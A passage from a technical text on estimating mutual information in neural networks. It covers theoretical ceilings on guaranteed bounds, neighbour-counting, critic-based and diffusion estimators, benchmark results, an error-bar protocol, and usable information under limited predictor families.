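These results describe the worst case. If two variables depend on each other only through a few hidden factors, the number of factors matters more than K. Abdelaleem and colleagues report reliable estimates for 500-dimensional synthetic variables from as few as 256 samples. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) reports that 4,000 samples were enough when a single dimension linked the variables, even when each variable had 50 dimensions. Assuming few shared factors is reasonable for two recordings of one simple signal, but less safe for a photograph and its own activations,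 which share everything the layer retains.

### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

Large mutual information is hard to establish for a reason that does not depend on dimension. Suppose a procedure takes N sample pairs and outputs a number B, with the guarantee that B is no larger than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such a procedure can never report much. For every distribution and every N ≥ 50, with probability at least 0.96,

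B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

With a million samples, the most mutual information that can be certified is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. A thousand times as much data raises this limit by only 20 bits. Certifying 1,000 bits, a modest amount for a photograph, would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

Part of the paper's argument uses a contaminated distribution. Mutual information is the divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of matched pairs, such as a photograph with its own activations, and Q is the distribution of mismatched pairs. Suppose the procedure knows P exactly and receives N samples from Q. Now mix a little of P into Q:

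Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.

1. Q̃ is at least P/N everywhere, so the ratio P/Q̃ never exceeds N. Hence D(P‖Q̃) ≤ ln N, however large D(P‖Q) is.
2. A sample of N pairs from Q̃ contains no pair from P with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least 1/4. Such a sample has exactly the same distribution as a sample from Q.
3. The guarantee must hold for Q̃ as well. On samples from Q̃, the procedure can therefore exceed ln N at most 1% of the time.
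4. If it exceeded ln N more than 4% of the time on samples from Q, it would do so more than ¼ × 4% = 1% of the time on samples from Q̃, which step 3 rules out.

In this setting, a million samples cannot guarantee more than ln N ≈ 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. But the setting is artificial, because someone who knows P would normally know Q too.

The ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 comes from a related argument about entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. A sample of a million different photographs might come from a practically endless supply or from a fixed catalogue of 2⁴⁷ pictures, about 140 trillion. A million random draws from the catalogue would contain a repeat only about 0.4% of the time, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from the sample. A guaranteed lower bound on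 the entropy therefore cannot exceed 47 bits, the entropy of the catalogue.

McAllester and Stratos build such a catalogue for any distribution. They keep the kN² most probable values and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. The resulting distribution has entropy at most ln(2kN²) = 2 ln N + ln 2k. Setting k = 34 makes repeats among the rare values unlikely enough for the 96% in the theorem, and ln 68 ≈ 4.2 is less than the 5 it allows.

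### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to lower bounds that are guaranteed for every distribution. An estimate without a guarantee can exceed the ceiling and still be close to the truth. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracting the second model's log-loss from the first's. Each log-loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low. For shuffled pairs of news articles, the estimate was −2.4 bits, although mutual information is never negative. On synthetic data with a true value of 106 nats, the method came within about 2 nats.

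The number of samples needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with its value, which Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) still list among the fundamental barriers to estimation in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They found no estimator that was best in every setting.

Assumptions about the distribution also remove the ceiling. For 128 independent pairs of Gaussian variables, each with correlation 0.9, the mutual information is −64 ln(1 − 0.81) = 106 nats. If the data are known to have this form, only the correlation needs to be estimated, and a few hundred samples are enough. Counting can also work if a variable has fewer possible values than there are samples, as in the three-bit example, where X and Y have only 16 combinations of values. Without such knowledge, the data could still have come from the contaminated distribution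 or the catalogue.

Upper bounds on entropy do not face the same ceiling. A model's expected log-loss is never below the true entropy, and we can estimate that loss by averaging over fresh samples. If the loss never exceeds F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average lies within

F √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of its expected value. The margin shrinks at the ordinary rate of 1/√N, even when the entropy is large. A lower bound on entropy is harder because it amounts to a proof that no model, however clever, could predict the data better. Well-encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, and a sample of it cannot prove that there is no key.

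### Why the target is easier than the input

Predictive information avoids most of these problems when the target has few values. I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), which is at most 2.3 nats for ten classes and 6.9 nats for a thousand, far below the ceiling of 33 nats for a million samples. We can also estimate H(Y) accurately by counting labels, and subtracting a classifier's log-loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y).

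Suppose a ten-class classifier gives every class a probability of at least 0.001, so its loss is at most 6.9 nats. On 10,000 fresh examples, the formula above gives a margin of 0.11 nats with 99% confidence, regardless of how many components Z has. If the average loss on those examples is 0.05 nats, the expected loss is at most 0.16 nats. The sufficiency gap is at most the expected loss, so Z has lost at most 0.16 of a possible 2.3 nats. A high loss would be inconclusive, because it could come from a poor classifier rather than from information missing in Z.

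The estimation method still matters, even with few classes. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions by which units are active, and computes a single linear function (plus a constant) in each. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates how much the region reveals about the label by counting labels in each region. This quantity is finite and needs no bins, though it can be larger or smaller than I(Z;Y). In large networks nearly every region contains a single sample, so the region appears to determine the label, and the estimate approaches the full label entropy whether or not the network has learned anything. Standard bias corrections do not fix this. Merging regions with nearly the same linear map helps in borderline cases, but the experimenter must choose how similar the maps have to be.

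The classifier approach does not work for retained information, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), when X is a photograph. A model that reconstructs X from Z gives an upper bound on H(X|Z), but an image model also gives only an upper bound on H(X). Subtracting one upper bound from the other gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on I(X;Z).

Minimality is therefore harder to check than sufficiency, though it can be easy to refute. With ten equally common classes and noiseless labels, a minimal sufficient representation retains log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Any lower bound on I(X;Z) above 3.32 bits rules out minimality, even if the bound is far below the true value. For example, if a critic confidently and almost always picks the right photograph for a given Z out of 1,000 candidates, Z retains at least about 10 bits.

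Confirming minimality requires an upper bound on I(X;Z) that is close to 3.32 bits. In a noiseless network with continuous inputs and tanh units, I(X;Z) is infinite, so no such bound exists. If the encoder adds noise with a known distribution, we can fit a model to Z, use its log-loss as an upper bound on h(Z), and subtract the known h(Z|X). This gives an upper bound on I(X;Z), but it can be much too high if the model fits Z poorly. Noisy labels also make the target value uncertain. The minimum I(X;Z) for a sufficient representation is H(S), the entropy of the groups of inputs with identical label probabilities, and we cannot establish from a finite sample that two probabilities are exactly equal.

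## Estimators of mutual information and how they perform

Every estimator of mutual information approximates the same ratio. For two values u and v, the pointwise information is

i(u,v) = log [ p(u,v) / (p(u) p(v)) ],

which is positive when u and v occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Mutual information is the average of i(u,v) over matched pairs, meaning pairs that occurred together. In the three-bit example, a and Y have a pointwise information of log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits when they agree and log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 bits when they differ. They agree nine times in ten, so the average is 0.53 bits.

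Mutual information is defined in terms of probability distributions, but with real data we have only samples. We can estimate it by counting nearby samples, training a network to output the ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginal densities, or fitting models to the distributions.

### Counting neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, gave the standard counting method, which goes by their initials, KSG. For each of N sample pairs:

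1. Find the distance ε to the k-th nearest other pair. The distance between two pairs is the larger of the distance between their u values and the distance between their v values.
2. Count the other samples whose u value is closer than ε, and call the number n_u. Count n_v in the same way.

The estimate is

I(U;V) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n_u + 1) + ψ(n_v + 1) ],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for small counts.

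If U and V were independent, the square of half-width ε around a pair would contain about n_u n_v / N other pairs, but it contains k. With N = 10,000, k = 3 and n_u = n_v = 50, the expected number under independence is 0.25, and 3 is twelve times as many. The logarithm of 12 is 2.5 nats, and the formula gives 2.3.

KSG needs no training, but its estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k), or 8.3 nats in this example, because the k − 1 nearer pairs always count towards both n_u and n_v. It also assumes that the density hardly changes within the square, which fails in high dimensions because the nearest neighbours are far away. A related method, weighted Kozachenko-Leonenko (WKL), uses neighbour distances to estimate the entropies of U, V and the pair, and then combines them.

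### Training a critic

A critic T(u,v) is a network that scores pairs. Its training data are matched pairs and mismatched pairs, which combine the u of one sample with the v of another. Any critic gives a lower bound, named after Donsker and Varadhan:

I(U;V) ≥ E_matched[T] − log E_mismatched[e^T]

The two sides are equal when T is the pointwise information plus any constant. **MINE** (mutual information neural estimation) trains the network to maximize the right-hand side.

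Suppose a critic for a and Y scores 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Matched pairs agree 90% of the time and mismatched pairs 50%, so the bound is 0.9 − ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.280 nats. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats. The bound equals this value if the critic instead scores ln 1.8 when they agree and ln 0.2 when they differ.

**NWJ**, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, removes the logarithm:

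I(U;V) ≥ E_matched[T] − E_mismatched[e^(T−1)]

Since log x never exceeds x/e, NWJ is never higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound for the same critic. With the simple critic above, NWJ gives 0.216 nats. Its advantage over MINE is that averages over fresh samples estimate both of its terms without bias. MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average, so its estimate is too high on average.

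Both methods depend on the average of an exponential, which a few rare pairs can dominate. Suppose a critic scores 20 on every matched pair and 0 on all 1,000 mismatched pairs in a sample. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate is then 20 nats. But if one in 1,000 mismatched pairs in the full distribution scores 20, the true bound is 6.9 nats, and a sample of 1,000 contains no such pair 37% of the time. McAllester and Stratos use this argument against a theorem in the original MINE paper, which stated that a moderate number of samples gives accurate estimates. They found that the theorem rests on a misapplied inequality.

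**SMILE** reduces the variance by clipping the critic's score to between −τ and τ inside the exponential. But clipping a high score also lowers the term subtracted in the formula, so SMILE can overestimate mutual information.

### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE, the loss behind much contrastive learning, uses a batch of K matched pairs. For each u in the batch, the critic has to pick out its partner from the K values of v:

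I(U;V) ≥ average over i of log [ e^T(u_i,v_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j e^T(u_i,v_j) ) ]

The expression equals log K minus the cross-entropy of this K-way classification. The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, and its other terms are positive, so the fraction is at most K and the expression cannot exceed log K for any critic.

Ten independent pairs of Gaussian variables, each with correlation 0.9, share −5 log₂(1 − 0.81) ≈ 12 bits of information. An estimate from a batch of 128 can reach at most log₂ 128 = 7 bits. Reaching 12 bits takes a batch of more than 4,000, and the critic would still have to pick the right partner almost every time. A batch of 4,096 contains 16.8 million combinations to score. Separable critics make this practical because they encode each u and v only once, then score each combination with the dot product of the two codes.

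McAllester and Stratos tested the estimators on 128 Gaussian pairs that shared 106 nats. With a batch size of 128, InfoNCE gave 4.85 nats, its ceiling of ln 128. NWJ gave 50 and MINE 35, even though the experimenters tuned each method using the true value. They add that NWJ and MINE are highly unstable at this level of information, so these figures overstate how well the two methods perform.

### When the encoder's density is known

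If the encoder adds noise with a known distribution, no critic has to be trained. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give bounds that bracket I(X;Z) from both sides. Draw a batch x₁, …, x_K and one representation z_i for each input. Then

average of log [ p(z_i|x_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j p(z_i|x_j) ) ] ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ average of log [ p(z_i|x_i) / ( (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} p(z_i|x_j) ) ],

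where both averages are also over batches. The only difference is whether the denominator includes the input that produced z_i.

Both inequalities hold because a divergence is never negative. The denominators estimate p(z), the overall density of the representation. On the left, the z values in a batch follow exactly the mixture m(z) in the denominator, so the bound is below I(X;Z) by the average of D(m‖p). On the right, the mixture m′(z) comes from other inputs and is independent of z_i, so the bound is above I(X;Z) by the average of D(p‖m′).

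For the encoder that copies a and flips it with probability 0.2, I(X;Z) is 0.278 bits. A batch of two inputs gives a lower bound of 0.139 bits and an upper bound of 0.600 bits. With a batch of 100, the bounds are 0.275 and 0.281 bits.

The lower bound is InfoNCE with the best possible critic, so it still cannot exceed log K. The upper bound has no such limit and can be far too high. Suppose a layer adds Gaussian noise, K is 128, and the nearest other activation in the batch is typically 10 noise standard deviations away. The bounds are then 4.85 nats and roughly 55 nats, too wide a range to be useful. The method works when the noise is large enough for the noisy activations of different inputs to overlap.

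Computing the bounds also requires the full density p(z|x). If only the measured layer adds noise, this density is a Gaussian centred on the noiseless activations. If earlier layers add noise too, p(z|x) is a mixture, which Goldfeld and colleagues approximated by sample propagation.

### Modelling the distributions

The **difference of entropies** method, proposed by McAllester and Stratos, trains one model of U alone and one of U given V, and subtracts the second model's log-loss from the first's. On the 106-nat Gaussian test, it gave 104.2 nats whether the models were Gaussian, like the data, or logistic. On text, where the true value is unknown, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations.

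The errors of the two models may not cancel, and Foresti and colleagues describe the resulting bias as significant for density models fitted this way.

**Normalising flows** are invertible networks with a tractable density. Separate flows map U and V to simple distributions without changing their mutual information. If the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²), where the sum is over their canonical correlations. If they are not, this formula can be badly wrong. For example, if U is a zero-mean Gaussian and V is U multiplied by +1 or −1 with equal probability, each variable is Gaussian and their correlation is zero. The formula therefore gives zero, even though V determines the absolute value of U. A more flexible model of the joint distribution reduces this error but makes the mutual information harder to compute.

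**Diffusion-based** estimators add noise to U gradually until nothing of it is left. A network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy value u_t, both with and without access to v. MINDE, the best-known method of this kind, then computes

I(U;V) ≈ ½ ∫ E‖ s(u_t|v) − s(u_t) ‖² dt

for noise added at unit rate. If V says nothing about U, the two scores coincide and the integral is zero. The MINDE-C version adds noise only to U, while MINDE-J adds it to both variables. InfoBridge compares two random processes that join u to v, one built from matched pairs and the other from mismatched pairs. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* extends the idea to discrete data. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that the method stayed precise as the number of dimensions and categories grew, in tests where other neural estimators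 failed early.

**Compression before estimation** maps U and V to short codes and applies an ordinary estimator to the codes. By the data processing inequality, compression can lower the mutual information but not raise it. The loss can be large when U and V are compressed separately. For example, if U is a photograph, a compressor trained to reconstruct photographs keeps the features that vary most between them, which may not be the features they share with V.

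### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing estimators requires data whose mutual information is known but not trivial to compute. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski et al., 2023) provides 40 such tasks, made by taking simple distributions with known information, such as Gaussians, and applying invertible maps that leave the information unchanged. One of these maps twists the data into spirals. InfoNCE generally did best of the methods compared. But the variables have at most 50 dimensions and share at most 1.71 nats, which is well below the level at which the ceilings matter.

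*Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (Hashmani, Pettee et al., 2025) uses the same principle to make realistic images. It passes correlated Gaussian variables through two invertible generative models, one that produces cars and one that produces frogs. Each image has 3,072 values, and the two images in a pair share a known amount of information, although they look unrelated. On datasets of 10,000 pairs sharing up to 1.39 nats, the typical errors of eight critic-based estimators ranged from 0.09 nats for NWJ to 0.30 nats. The shared information passed through a single hidden factor, which probably made the task easier than the size of the images suggests.

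The July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues covers a wider range. One half starts from distributions with known mutual information and transforms each variable separately, either with simple formulas or with trained flows that bend the data into circles, moons and S-shaped curves. The other half uses pairs of different real images from the same randomly chosen class. If each image determines its class and the two images share no other information, their mutual information equals the entropy of the class, which is at most 2.3 nats for ten classes. A continuous version links the brightness of the two images instead of their class.

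The first table shows average estimates over ten runs for two sets of four Gaussian variables that share 8 nats.

| Training samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| MINE | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| NWJ | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| KSG | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| WKL | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| MINDE-C | 360 | 28.9 | 8.1 | 7.8 |

The critics were almost as good with 1,000 samples as with 100,000, but their estimates levelled off below the true value. MINDE-C was useless with 100 samples but close to the true value with 10,000. The second table fixes the number of samples at 100,000, and each added pair of variables adds 2 nats of mutual information.

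| Variables on each side | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True value** | **2** | **8** | **32** | **128** |
| InfoNCE | 1.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| MINE | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| NWJ | 2.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| KSG | 2.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| WKL | 2.0 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 60.7 |
| MINDE-C | 2.0 | 7.8 | 31.0 | 99.6 |

InfoNCE stopped at 6.24 nats, the logarithm of 512. Only MINDE tracked the true mutual information beyond 30 nats. WKL came closer to the true value than the critic-based estimators, but its estimates varied widely between runs. MINDE's accuracy also depended on the shape of the data distribution. Transforming each Gaussian variable to be uniform leaves the mutual information at 128 nats, but it lowered MINDE-C's estimate from 100 to 50 nats.

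The ranking changed on real images. On raw MNIST pixels with 2.3 nats of shared class information, MINE was off by 0.40 nats, MINDE-C by 0.51 and NWJ by 1.36, while KSG, WKL and InfoNCE exceeded the time limit. The critics failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs. When a trained image network compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE were all within 0.03 nats of the truth at every level of information. With 512 numbers the critics were still within 0.05 nats, but KSG exceeded the time limit and MINDE became numerically unstable. Compression therefore helped the neural estimators as well as the neighbour-counting estimators it was designed for.

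According to Foresti and colleagues, estimators based on neighbour counts are the most accurate and need the least computation in a few dimensions, critic-based estimators suit compact representations that share little information, and diffusion-based estimators suit high mutual information with plenty of data.

### Failures at high information

Every method in the benchmark was inaccurate when a few variables shared a lot of information. With 10,000 samples and 10 nats of mutual information, the best average error on the plain Gaussian test was 1.9 nats. Bending the data increased the error. For example, at 5 nats, InfoNCE's error rose from 0.3 on Gaussian variables to 3.2 on the S-shaped curve.

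Part of the explanation is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. For example, let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let V be the index of the interval containing U when we divide the range into n equal parts. The mutual information is log n, and we need at least n samples to observe every value of V.

Rounding is another cause. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ and mutual information I, a small error in ρ produces an error about e^(2I) times as large in the estimate of I. At 10 nats the factor is 485 million, so an error of one part in a billion shifts the estimate by half a nat. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic distinguishes correlations only up to about 1 − 10⁻⁶, or 6.6 nats.

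Diffusion methods can lose information because training starts from slightly noisy data. Two Gaussian variables with unit variance and correlation 1 − 10⁻⁹ have 10 nats of mutual information. Adding noise with a variance of 10⁻⁵ to each lowers this to 5.4 nats, and an estimator that starts at that noise level cannot recover the rest.

The pointwise information can also vary greatly from one pair to the next. Foresti and colleagues built a channel that often outputs the same "failure" value on both sides and otherwise transmits a message. At 5 nats of mutual information, every method's estimate was off by 0.95 to 2.2 nats, because the average depends on estimating both kinds of event accurately.

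### Why shared dimensions matter more than pixels

Abdelaleem and colleagues use a linear Gaussian model to work out how many samples a given latent dimension requires. The latent dimension is the number of hidden factors through which U and V are related. In any finite sample, unrelated variables appear slightly correlated by chance, and a real correlation becomes detectable only when it exceeds this background. If U and V are related through L independent pairs of factors, each with correlation ρ, random matrix theory gives the threshold

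N > L (1 − ρ)² / (2ρ²).

If 4 bits are spread evenly over 10 pairs, each pair has a correlation of 0.65 and the threshold is between one and two samples. Over 100 pairs, the correlation is 0.23 and the threshold is about 550 samples. Over 500 pairs, the correlation is 0.11 and the threshold is about 18,000 samples. With the total information fixed, adding factors means there are more to find and each has a weaker correlation.

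Detection becomes possible at the threshold, but accurate estimation takes more. The formula also doesn't account for having to learn how the factors map to the data. To test whether the pattern still holds, Abdelaleem and colleagues passed Gaussian factors through fixed random networks to produce 500 values for each variable. With 10 pairs of factors, InfoNCE came close to the true 4 bits after a few hundred samples. With 100 pairs, it recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs it remained far below the true value.

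Several other methods failed on the 10-factor data. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, a method that compresses each side separately gave 1.6 bits from 16,384 samples, and MINDE-C gave 131 bits. MINDE-C's success in the 2026 benchmark is consistent with this failure, because the variables there formed separate simple pairs and there were 100,000 samples.

A low latent dimension is a poor assumption for retained information, because an input shares with its activations everything the layer keeps. The latent dimension is therefore close to the layer's dimension, unless the layer is narrow or very noisy.

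### A protocol with error bars

Few estimators come with a warning when they fail. Abdelaleem and colleagues combine several checks into a procedure that returns either an estimate with an interval or a statement that estimation failed:

1. **Choose a critic.** Start with InfoNCE and a separable critic whose architecture suits the data. If the estimate levels off near the logarithm of the batch size, increase the batch or switch to SMILE.
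2. **Stop early.** Keep some pairs out of training and compute the estimate on them after every epoch. Choose the epoch at which this held-out estimate peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that epoch.
3. **Subsample.** Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10. Estimate the information separately in each part, and take the mean and standard deviation for each γ.
4. **Enlarge the code.** Repeat with longer critic codes until the estimates stop rising.
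5. **Test for a straight line.** Fit a quadratic curve to the estimates as a function of γ. If the quadratic coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the largest γ and fit again. If only γ up to 5 remains, report failure.
6. **Extrapolate.** Fit a straight line and read off its value at γ = 0, together with its prediction interval.

Each part contains N/γ samples, so γ = 0 corresponds to unlimited data. The straight line is appropriate if the leading error is proportional to one over the sample size. Strong curvature means that higher-order errors also matter, which makes extrapolation unsafe.

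The second step is unusual, since machine learning normally reports held-out results. Training estimates rise past the true value without any sign. Held-out estimates rise and then collapse as the critic overfits. Their peak shows when to stop, but its value is usually too low because the critic was not optimised for the held-out pairs. Reporting the training value corrects for this, but that value is no longer a lower bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues justify using it by assuming that the trained critic is close to the best possible one.

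A probabilistic critic is designed for cases where mutual information is high. Each encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a fixed code, and a penalty keeps that distribution close to a standard Gaussian. This stops the critic from memorising a precise code for every training sample. On a version of the 500-value test with 8 bits of mutual information, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, and plain SMILE overestimated by more as samples were added. SMILE with probabilistic codes was accurate from about 100 samples.

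When the true value was 4 bits, the protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384. The second estimate has a smaller margin, but its error is three times that margin. The margins reflect scatter around the fitted line, so they don't include any error that all the subsets share.

The 40 tasks of Czyż and colleagues show the same weakness more clearly. The protocol usually matched or improved on plain InfoNCE. On a 50-dimensional Gaussian task with a true value of 1.62 nats, for example, it gave 1.60 ± 0.03 instead of 1.4. But on a three-dimensional spiral task with a true value of 1.02 nats, a small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04 and still passed the straight-line test, while a critic with wider layers gave 0.99 ± 0.05. The test detects a shortage of data, but it can miss a critic that is too simple, because the critic's error can be the same at every sample size.

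The protocol's best image result was on noisy MNIST. Each pair contained a rotated and rescaled digit and a different example of the same digit on a noisy background. The digit's identity carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. A bend in the fitted points suggests that fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give too low an estimate.

A similar test paired different CIFAR photographs of the same class. With critics trained from scratch, the estimates were still rising at the largest sample sizes. With a frozen, pretrained ResNet-20 image network beneath the critic, the estimates settled quickly at about 3 bits for 10 classes and 4 bits for 100, against maxima of 3.32 and 6.64. Abdelaleem and colleagues treat these plateaus as empirical upper limits and attribute the shortfall to similar-looking classes. However, a frozen network's features cannot contain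 more information than the photographs, so the plateaus are not upper limits on the information the photographs share. The network may have lost some of the 2.6 bits missing for 100 classes.

### Checks for a network layer

A single number for I(X;Z) means little unless the reader can tell what was measured and whether the method could have given a different answer. These checks should accompany it:

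- **The noise.** State the noise distribution and scale, and whether the network passes the noisy activations on to the next layer. Without noise, the true value is usually infinite or fixed by the size of the dataset.
- **The ceiling.** Give the batch size and its logarithm next to any InfoNCE value. An estimate of 6.8 bits from a batch of 128 may mean 7 bits or 700.
- **Both sides.** If p(z|x) is known, report the upper and lower minibatch bounds. Evidence of minimality requires the upper one.
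- **Shuffled pairs.** Pair each activation with the wrong input and repeat the estimate, which should be close to zero. Any departure from zero, such as the −2.4 bits that McAllester and Stratos obtained for shuffled articles, indicates the size of the method's error.
- **A known answer.** Run the same estimator, at the same dimension and sample size, on a layer whose information can be calculated. Ten units that copy ten independent standard Gaussian inputs and add noise with standard deviation 0.1 retain 33 bits. A method that gives 7 bits here cannot show that a trained layer retains only 7.
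- **More data and larger critics.** Repeat the estimate on subsets of the data, with wider critics and with several random seeds. A change between two epochs of training should be larger than the variation from these sources.
- **Known inequalities.** In a chain of noisy layers, neither I(X;Z) nor I(Z;Y) can rise with depth, and I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y) or I(X;Z). Multiplying the noisy activations by ten should leave the estimate unchanged. A violation larger than the error bars means that at least one of the estimates is wrong.
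- **A second method.** Compare estimators that fail in different directions. With too few samples, KSG gives values that are too low and MINDE gives values that are far too high, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two critics.

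## Usable information: what a limited predictor can extract

Mutual information is hard to estimate partly because it places no limit on how powerful the predictor can be. A layer's output usually goes to a particular kind of predictor, such as a linear classifier. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines how much information a given kind of predictor can extract.

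Choose a predictive family V, meaning a set of allowed predictors such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest expected log-loss that predictors in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when they receive Z. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest they can reach without Z. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

The family V must include predictors that ignore Z, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the fraction of variance explained.

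Ordinary classifiers can ignore Z and output the label frequencies, so for them H_V(Y) = H(Y). The split of log-loss into three parts then gives

I_V(Z→Y) = I(Z;Y) − (smallest head error in V),

so usable information never exceeds mutual information.

### The XOR example

Let Z be two fair, independent bits (a, b), and let Y = a⊕b, which is 1 when the bits differ. The pair determines Y, so I(Z;Y) is 1 bit. A logistic regression computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its scores for the four inputs always satisfy

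s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₀₁ + s₁₀.

Good predictions need low scores on the left and high scores on the right, which the equation rules out. To find the best possible loss, let m be half of either sum. The loss on an input with Y = 0 is log₂(1 + eˢ), a convex function of s, so its average over 00 and 11 is at least log₂(1 + eᵐ). Similarly, the average over 01 and 10 is at least log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The mean of these two bounds is smallest at m = 0, where it is 1 bit. Guessing also has a loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

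If we recode the pair as (a⊕b, b), the mutual information is still 1 bit because the recoding is invertible. A logistic regression with score 20(a⊕b) − 10 has a loss of about 0.00007 bits, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like. The usable information therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit.

### Why processing can add usable information

By the data processing inequality, replacing Z with f(Z) cannot increase mutual information with Y. This holds because a reader with no computational limits who can predict Y from f(Z) can also predict it from Z by computing f first. The argument fails for logistic regression, which cannot compute a⊕b first. It still works for any predictor family that contains g∘f whenever it contains g.

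Xu and colleagues consider this failure desirable because decrypting a message creates usable information: a language model can predict a label from the plain text but not from the encrypted text. The inequality suits communication channels, where it limits how many bits can get through. In machine learning, it would imply that feature extraction never helps, because no feature computed from an image has more mutual information with the label than the pixels do. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, explains that a feature only makes existing information easier to use.

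Usable information can also fall and then rise across the layers of one network. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to recover a token's identity from its state at each layer. Accuracy fell towards the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers and dropped again near the end. Mutual information would not show this pattern if the states identify the whole prompt at every layer, as the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies.

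### The criterion for a chosen family

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) redefines sufficiency and minimality relative to a family V of classifiers. In its setting, one party trains an encoder and freezes it, and another then trains a classifier from V on the encoder's output.

A representation is V-sufficient if no other representation has more usable information about the label. In the XOR example, (a⊕b, b) is V-sufficient for logistic regression and (a, b) is not, although both are sufficient in the ordinary sense.

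Ordinary minimality is defined by I(X;Z), which has no direct counterpart here because a classifier that outputs "dog" or "cat" cannot output a photograph. Dubois and colleagues instead define minimality using arbitrary labellings of the inputs within one class, such as a random split of the dogs into two groups. A V-sufficient representation is V-minimal if it has the least usable information about such labellings, averaged over all labellings and classes. With noiseless labels, this minimum is zero, so no classifier in V can tell one dog from another. If V contains every predictor, V-minimal sufficiency is the same as ordinary minimal sufficiency.

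Their main theorem is that if Z is V-sufficient and V-minimal, every classifier in V that minimises the training loss also reaches the best possible test loss, on any training set with at least one example per class. The proof is by contradiction. If a classifier fit the training examples of one class, say dogs, perfectly but erred on an unseen dog, its outputs would separate some unseen dogs from the training dogs. Whether a dog was in the training set is one of the arbitrary labellings, so a shifted version of the classifier would predict that labelling better than chance, and Z could not be V-minimal.

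The theorem assumes noiseless labels, finitely many inputs and log-loss. It also requires that some predictor in V can output a probability of exactly 1, and that a predictor's output at one point can be shifted to any value without leaving V or changing the order of its outputs. Dubois and colleagues argue that practical classifiers meet both conditions, with floating-point rounding producing the exact 1, but logistic regression does not meet them together.

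In a variant of the three-bit example, Y = a, with no labelling mistakes. The encoder starts at +1 if a = 1 and at −1 if a = 0, then moves by 0.1 if b = 0 or by 0.2 if b = 1, in a direction decided by a coin toss. Within a class, the average value of Z is the same for every input. Logistic regression can use Z only when averages differ, so Z is both sufficient and minimal for it.

Suppose every training example happens to have b = 0, so the points lie at ±0.9 and ±1.1. A steep logistic regression with its threshold at 0.85 fits them almost perfectly but misclassifies unseen points at 0.8. The proof requires turning this classifier into a detector of unseen inputs, which needs a function that is flat above 0.85 and changes below it. A network with a hidden layer can compute such a function, but a logistic regression cannot.

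More generally, the theorem requires Z to be V-minimal for the true distribution, including unseen inputs. An encoder trained on a finite sample may not produce such a Z, so the theorem moves the problem of generalisation from the classifier to the encoder.

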